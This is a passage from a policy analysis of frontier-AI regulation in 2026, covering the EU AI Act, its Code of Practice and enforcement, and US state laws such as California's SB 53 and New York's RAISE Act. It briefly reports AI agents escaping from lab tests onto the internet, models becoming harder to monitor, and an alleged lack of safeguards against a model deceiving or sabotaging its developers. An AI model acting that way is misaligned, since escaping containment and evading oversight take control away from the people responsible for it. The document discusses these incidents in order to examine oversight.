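Companies still released new models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, as Bloomberg reported in *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). On 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but initially restricted access, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon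 as its new frontier model* (2026).

The releases are weak evidence that restraint provokes rivals. A company usually starts work on a model months before releasing it, so a launch in late August or September probably reflects decisions made before the pauses. The statements are weak evidence that restraint spreads, because they were easy to make. The companies had also all watched the same break-ins, which gave each of them its own reason for caution, whether or not a competitor had paused.

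The pauses were also brief and partial. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and a rival that expected it to resume within weeks had little reason to change its plans. Rivals might react more strongly to a law that held developers back for a year. But the reaction might also be weaker, because the law would bind every developer in the country and rivals could read its terms, whereas they had to guess how long OpenAI would wait.

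The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle this question. Researchers would need dated records of how much computing power rivals used for training, and how long they spent on safety tests, before and after a competitor paused. They would also need a pause that did not follow an incident that alarmed everyone, or a group of similar companies that had not heard of the pause. No public account of the 2026 pauses provides such a comparison.

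## The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union has turned much of what AI companies promised in Seoul into law. Its AI Act, which applies directly in all 27 member states, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. They cover any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The enforcement record is short, but companies and governments have been reacting to the law since it was a draft, so there is some evidence on whether a stricter rule drives developers and partners away.

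### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, have heavier duties. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

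*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, sets four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the models' development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

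Article 55 does not specify how long tests should last or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies more detail. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this by other means.

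Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company first writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it then assesses at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with limits it set in advance. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

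By the time of release, the company sends the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one that has already proved safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often requires signatories to adopt at least the state of the art, so the standard rises as safety practice improves.

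The Code also specifies "undue delay" in days. A company has two days to send a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

| Subject | Seoul commitments and Paris Call | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Companies promise to publish one | Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
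| Outside evaluation | Companies support it where they consider it appropriate | The Code requires it, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Signatories work towards a common classification | The Act requires reports and the Code sets deadlines |
| Unacceptable risk | Each company sets its own limits and promises to respect them | Each company still sets its own limits, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
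| Penalty | None | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act goes furthest beyond the baseline by giving a regulator the right to check companies and punish them. It adds much less restraint, because companies still choose their own limits. A developer that follows the Code may give its rivals a few weeks' head start while it tests, but it would probably have done much of that testing anyway. The models in which restraint makes a rival speed up therefore hardly apply to the Act as it stands.

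### A ceiling for the member states

The same law stops EU members from going much further. According to the first recital in its introduction, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to. The Commission alone supervises and enforces the duties on general-purpose models. If Spain wanted to require an extra month of testing before developers could sell frontier models there, it would have to persuade the rest of the EU to change the common rule.

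The Act's limit on stricter national rules has exceptions. A member state may give workers more protection when their employers use AI, and it may restrict the police use of facial recognition in public places more tightly. The Act does not cover national security. The EU treaties also let a government ask the Commission to approve a stricter measure, though on narrow grounds. Italy adopted a national AI law in September 2025 that covers matters such as harmful deepfakes, but the law includes a clause stating that it creates no new obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the Act.

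This arrangement answers the objection about duplicated effort, at least inside Europe, because a developer faces one set of duties instead of 27 and deals with one regulator. But it also prevents the kind of experiment Brandeis recommended, since no member state can try a tougher testing rule and show the others how it works. The EU can exceed the common minimum itself, but it mostly denies its members that freedom.

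### Who signed, and what became of the Seoul promises

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said in July 2025 that other parts would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

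Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Not signing does not exempt any of these companies from the Act. The safety duties deterred few American developers from signing, and xAI, which had complained loudest about the rest of the Code, accepted the safety chapter.

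By comparison, ten of the sixteen companies that originally made a voluntary promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By that count, the other six, including IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Two companies that joined later had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve.

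*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

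*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with international risk-management standards and found similar weaknesses, though it did not score them. The companies often did not make clear why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. But the frameworks were ahead of the general standards in some ways, such as their procedures for reporting serious incidents.

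These studies assess what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Outsiders cannot score compliance with the Code in the same way, because companies send most of the documents to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce systemic risk. Several signatories still publish detailed reports on new models, but they did so before the Code existed, so the reports are little evidence of the law's effect.

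Compliance with the Act has been incomplete too. A year after the duty to publish a training summary took effect, more than thirty companies had not published one, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those companies received letters about it, whereas no official had the job of writing to the companies that missed the Seoul deadline.

A signatory to the Code can still weaken its own framework. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, nobody had the power to object under the Seoul commitments. The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office its revised framework within five business days, which gives the regulator a chance to question the change, but the company does not need approval first.

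### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers began. One set went to the more than thirty companies without training summaries. The other went to providers of some of the most advanced models and asked how they protected their models, used independent evaluators and monitored models after release. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office may follow up with its own evaluation of the model.

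The summer's break-ins soon took up much of the AI Office's attention. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later described further questions sent to the two companies on 6 November. Among other things, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

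ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said she needed to question the companies because, although they had reported incidents as the Act requires, the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

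The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined a developer under these rules.

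A more serious doubt is whether the Commission has the capacity to judge the answers. Before its powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. Until those work, it depends largely on what developers tell it. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November, Uuk reported. They asked for the means to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and for the Commission to use its stronger powers as well as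 its right to ask questions.

Those stronger powers may be less useful than they seem. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could say it had shut that model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify what companies must change, perhaps by keeping models off the internet until the companies have solved the safety problem.

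### Models that stay inside the company

The break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* noted that another article exempts research and testing before that point. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concluded that internal research models and tests before sale generally fall outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

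The Commission has given two accounts of when the rules apply. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

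The text offers some support for both. Article 55 names risks from a model's development, which would be odd if it covered nothing before release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* also pointed out that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that has escaped onto the internet is certainly operating in those conditions. The companies can answer that they meant the tests to stay isolated, and a court may have to decide.

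The dispute matters most for models that are never sold. On the narrow reading, a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research would not have to give the AI Office an evaluation or an incident report until something went wrong in Europe, when it would be too late for an evaluation to serve its main purpose. The dispute matters less for a model that the developer later sells, because the Commission can treat the model's training and testing as early stages of a product it regulates.

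Rules that apply only once a model is sold may encourage companies to keep models internal for longer. If they do, rivals will know less about each other's progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay in observing that progress makes it harder for firms to hold back together. Extending the duties to internal models would solve this problem for developers in Europe, but the Commission would have little leverage over an American laboratory that sold nothing in the EU.

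### Costs, releases and investment

The best-known estimates of the Act's cost concern its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than its rules for general-purpose models. In 2021 researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) estimated for the Commission how many hours a company would need to meet each high-risk requirement and multiplied the hours by wages. They put the extra cost at up to about 17 per cent of the investment in a high-risk system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, applied that rate to AI investment in general and arrived at a cost of €31 billion over five years.

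CEPS researchers replied that 17 per cent was the upper limit for a company starting from nothing, and that only an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. If a tenth of investment went to such systems, the 17 per cent rate would add 1.7 per cent overall. These estimates do not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added to the draft later.

An invented example shows the rough scale of these costs. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and employs 50 people at €400,000 each to comply with the Act. The team costs €20 million, or 0.2 per cent of the developer's revenue. If a new model would raise its European sales by 10 per cent, releasing it there four weeks late would cost about another €15 million. A fine could reach €300 million. Compliance is therefore cheap for this developer, unless the delay lets a competitor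 take customers permanently. A company with revenue of €100 million would spend a fifth of it on the same team. The computing threshold spares most companies of that size, but a European challenger that crossed it would find compliance a far greater burden than OpenAI does.

The duties depend on where a developer sells, so moving abroad would not avoid them and leakage through relocation is unlikely. Developers are more likely to release a model late in Europe or not at all, as companies have done several times. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard until July 2023, months after its debut elsewhere, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised questions. In June 2024 Apple held back new AI features in Europe, citing European competition law. That summer, after a dispute over training on Europeans' personal data, Meta withheld image-processing models from European customers and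 complained about unpredictable regulation.

All these delays came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and other laws explain most of them. They show that companies will withhold products from a market of about 450 million people, which supporters of strict rules sometimes doubt, but not that the Act has made companies do so. There is less evidence from the period since then. In September 2026 the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, etailment reported. A developer may also hold a model back everywhere because it is dangerous, in which case its absence from Europe is not evidence of the effect of European law.

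Europe fell behind the United States in AI investment and model-building well before the Act. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 61 notable models from American institutions in 2023, 21 from the EU and 15 from China. Private investment in AI fell by 14 per cent that year in the EU and Britain together, while it rose by 22 per cent in the United States. The next year's edition counted 40 models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The European total fell before any of the Act's duties on models applied, and changes in how the researchers chose notable models may explain some of the drop. Fear of the coming law could have discouraged investors, as could several older problems.

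*The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, described many of the obstacles European companies face. They paid two to three times as much for electricity as American companies. Funds in the EU raised 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, while American funds raised 52 per cent. Three in ten of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over a billion dollars had moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi also blamed regulation, but the EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect in 2025 and cannot explain departures before 2022.

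Computing power is just as unevenly spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

European AI continued to attract investment after the duties took effect in August 2025. Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion a month later, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as lead investor. By July 2026 the EU had record investment in AI infrastructure, KIRO 7 reported, though it remained a distant third behind the United States and China. This doesn't show that the Act did no harm, because Mistral is only one company and AI spending was booming worldwide. To isolate the Act's effect, researchers would need to compare companies just above and just below the computing threshold, and Europe probably has too few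 of them.

### Pressure from Washington and the Omnibus

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code, Bloomberg reported. The Commission published the Code anyway. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules and named Mistral AI as a possible target. This is close to the retaliation that critics of stricter rules predict, but that dispute was mainly about online platforms, taxes and competition. A formal EU case against OpenAI and Anthropic would test the prediction more directly. Bloomberg noted that such a case could increase tensions with President Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

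European companies objected as well. In July 2025 more than forty of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral signed the Code within weeks. That September Draghi called for a pause on only the high-risk rules. He thought the Code and the Commission's guidelines had made companies' responsibilities clearer.

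The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education to 2 December 2027, and the rules for those built into products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

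The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to fine their providers. It did give some of the same companies more time to meet a duty that concerns labelling rather than the safety of the underlying model. Providers of generative AI systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026, four months longer than planned, to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The Omnibus was also stricter than the original Act in banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explained.

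The delay shows that a strict law can be passed before the standards and authorities it needs are ready, but it doesn't prove that Europe abandoned strict rules for frontier models. The general-purpose duties avoided this problem partly because they apply to few companies and have one regulator, and because the Code was ready, though only three weeks before it was needed.

### Whether the law kept the EU out of common texts

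The EU continued to take part in the international agreements after adopting the Act. It joined the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, a day after its member governments gave the Act final approval. It later signed the Council of Europe's convention and backed the leaders' appeal. The published lists for the Paris Call do not include the Commission, but three member states signed it. Developers in those states must already obey the Act, which is stricter than the Call.

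OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed both the Code and the Paris Call, which suggests that binding duties did not make them unwilling to accept voluntary ones. Google signed only the Code, and Meta signed neither.

It is harder to say whether the law shaped the common texts. At first the influence ran the other way, when the Code adopted the idea of setting risk limits in advance, which was central to the companies' safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments. The law may later have influenced the leaders' appeal of 2026, whose main demands resemble European duties. But the resemblance is only weak evidence of a ratchet, because Seoul and the G7 code had already covered some of those demands and anyone alarmed by the summer's break-ins might have asked for the same things.

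The EU has not won over the United States. Virkkunen said in the autumn that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared harm to innovation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That objection applies to any binding international rule, so a looser European law would probably not have removed it. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, also cited a Financial Times report that the Commission was trying again through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global rules with Congress but expected it to take time.

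## American state laws and the dispute over a federal minimum

While the federal government opposed binding rules abroad, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws on frontier models. Congress is debating whether a federal law should set only a minimum that states could exceed, or a ceiling as well. Countries face a similar question about an international baseline, so the American record offers some evidence of what happens when one government adopts stricter rules than others.

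The comparison between states and countries has limits. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can impose a ceiling that courts will enforce, but no legislature has that power over all countries. American states also share a market and a military. A developer that moves from California to Texas can still sell to Californians without crossing a national border, and California need not fear that Texas will use a more powerful model against it. The states can therefore provide evidence about leakage, duplicated effort and the ratchet, but almost none about whether restraint makes a hostile country speed up.

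### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's first attempt at a frontier-AI law, SB 1047, was its strictest. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, recounts this history in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares nine state, international and company frameworks.

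SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on a new model's risks when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers internal models, so California's law, though lighter, is clearer here. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

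New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill as passed was stricter than California's law. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing amendments with the legislature's leaders. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's definition of the developers covered. CSIS found that the final law also lacks the whistleblower protections and compulsory outside evaluation in earlier versions. But New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services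 to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The law adopted California's longer deadline but also required independent audits, which neither of the other states had done.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
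| Who has duties | Developers | Developers | Developers and outside evaluators |
| What developers publish | Safety framework and risk assessments | Safety framework and risk assessments | Safety framework and risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
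| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The three laws hardly conflict. A developer can meet every deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency, and can reuse most of a framework written for California in New York and Illinois. It still has to deal with several state offices, and Illinois's audits add a real cost. But an audit that satisfied Illinois would not breach the law in California or New York, where developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

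All three laws are narrower than the EU's because they concentrate on catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while a single death can count as a serious incident in Europe. They may also cover fewer models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties. The estimates probably miss some recent models, because developers seldom reveal how much computing power they use. Anthropic prepared to comply with SB 53 even though Epoch AI listed none of its models above 10²⁶.

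### A ratchet or a record of existing practice

CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frameworks it compared: developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. It calls these an emerging global baseline. However, the nine include California's vetoed bill, unfinished bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the voluntary Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Their similarity shows broad agreement on what a frontier law should contain, but only some of them are legally binding.

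CSIS prefers to explain the similarity by what it calls coevolution rather than by a ratchet. In its account, companies and governments influenced each other, and the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The 10²⁶ threshold came from a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden. The same few companies commented on nearly all the drafts.

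The order of events supports CSIS. Companies promised the four measures in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen months before SB 53 became law, and the first laws largely required them to do what they had already promised. Proposals that went well beyond those promises mostly failed. No later state bill in the comparison revived SB 1047's compulsory shutdown mechanism, and California's legislators added outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote.

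New York's experience fits poorly with the idea that state laws ratchet standards upward. New York modeled its law on California's, which meant weakening a stricter bill that had already passed. Other states may also find it easier to defend a law that developers already obey elsewhere than to write a stronger one. A successful first law can therefore spread quickly while keeping later laws from becoming much stricter.

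Illinois is the best evidence for a ratchet so far. Its legislators took the common framework and added an audit requirement, which companies had helped to keep out of the two earlier laws. A bill in Congress would now require yearly audits nationwide. Supporters of stricter rules predict this sequence, but the evidence for it is one state and a bill that has not passed. Audits had also been under discussion in California, New York and Brussels for years, so members of Congress could have got the idea elsewhere.

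### Compliance, cost and the threat to leave

Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025. It kept the framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it continued to treat as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause, which was not in the framework.

Anthropic may have separated its voluntary policy from its legal one for convenience, since the voluntary policy can change faster. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their published promises also gives them a reason to promise less in the documents it covers. A legislature can limit this by setting minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

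An early accusation under SB 53 shows why such a standard matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cyber capability. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had none in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

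If the state enforces only what a company has written, vague frameworks are harder to breach than precise ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments over the past two years.

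The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, compared with €300 million for the hypothetical developer in the European example. Disclosure may still change a company's behaviour, because customers, journalists and employees can compare its conduct with its published framework.

Compliance should also be cheap, as it is for large developers in Europe. California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and even at that level, a compliance team of ten people at $400,000 each would cost 0.8 per cent of revenue.

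Industry groups cite far larger numbers, but for a different set of laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it is very weak evidence of what three laws cost a handful of frontier developers.

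OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all headquartered in California when Newsom signed SB 53, and they remained there after it took effect. This is some evidence against leakage, but they would have gained little by moving, since New York's law, like the EU's, applies to developers wherever they are based. Companies might have been more likely to move if the laws had restricted where they could train models.

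### The case for a federal ceiling

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it asserted that some state AI laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

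This pressure is the nearest American equivalent to a partner retaliating against a country with stricter rules, and states have responded differently. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that resembled SB 53 but added protections for children. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

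Colorado replaced a 2024 law on high-risk AI systems with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled. Federal pressure was probably not the only cause, because the governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original law and the legislature had already postponed it. New York's governor, however, signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year.

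Supporters of a ceiling have a reasonable argument about who should set the rules. A developer usually sells much the same model throughout the country, so California's legislature can in effect regulate for people who cannot vote in its elections. States also lack the classified information and specialist staff needed to judge some of the most serious risks. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, adds that differing definitions and conflicting requirements burden companies that operate nationwide. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so.

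Contradictory duties of that kind are a good reason for Congress to intervene, but the three frontier laws contain no comparable contradiction. Schruers also warned about the cost to smaller businesses, but most of them fall below the frontier laws' thresholds. The national security argument is a better reason for having federal experts lead model testing than for stopping a state from requiring companies to publish what they find.

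A ceiling can also become outdated before Congress agrees to raise it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, accepts that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a proposal to block state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers who warned Congress in June 2026 that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state protections in court.

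They were objecting to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released that month. It would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, it would have created a national system of transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the leading state rules nationwide standards.

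Both sides' descriptions of the draft were partly right. People in states without a frontier law would have gained protection, but California, New York and Illinois could have lost the power to add to it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three states' frontier laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the override would extend beyond catastrophic risk to California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and parts of its law on watermarking AI content.

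### Uniformity without a federal statute

OpenAI proposes that states create a national standard themselves by passing matching laws. Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He credits California with establishing the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding independent verification. He still wants a federal law under which federal experts would lead the testing of the most advanced systems and developers would have clear duties, including audits. But matching state laws could give companies fairly uniform rules while Congress deliberates, and give Congress a tested text to start from.

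The approach has worked reasonably well so far because the three laws differ little, but nothing requires states to keep their laws similar. Michigan's bill would cover developers that spend far less on computing than SB 53's threshold implies, and any legislature can depart from the common text after a serious incident.

OpenAI also wants the common text to limit what states do. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and urges states to keep to three elements: safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. If states followed that advice strictly, they would create an informal ceiling, and no state would test the next improvement as Illinois tested audits. His account of how the standard developed therefore supports letting states experiment more strongly than he seems to intend.

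The White House chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

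The main advantage of the voluntary accord with the president is that the most important American developers accepted it at once. Google and Meta signed it, though neither joined the Paris Call six weeks later, and Meta had also refused the EU's Code of Practice. A voluntary accord also leaves state law intact, so it need not prevent stricter rules.

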